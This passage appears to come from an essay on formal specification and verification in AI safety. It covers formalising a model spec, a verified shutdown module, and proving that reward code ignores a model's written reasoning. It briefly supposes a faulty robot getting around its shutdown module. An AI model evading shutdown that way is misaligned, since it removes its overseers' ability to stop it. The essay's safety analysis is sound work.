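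Advocates of formal specifications fairly reply that informal ones have the same gaps, which are harder to find. Anyone who tried to formalise the Model Spec would have to decide what happens when good intentions and safety conflict, and would find the contradiction before training began. Zave's work on Chord benefited from formalisation in the same way. A formal specification also doesn't have to define everything people value. It might only prohibit a system from exceeding a certain dose of a drug or opening a certain valve.

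The two sides agree most about small components. Carey still saw a role for proof, and argued for systems whose shutdown depends on one small verified module instead of on a correct description of everything people want. His own examples show that the module isn't enough, because a faulty robot may find a way around it. But proofs about components this small are feasible, and the code that computes rewards is an obvious place to use them. Trying to prove that the reward never depends on the written reasoning would have caught the errors at both Google and Anthropic, though such a proof would not show whether the reward favours the right behaviour.
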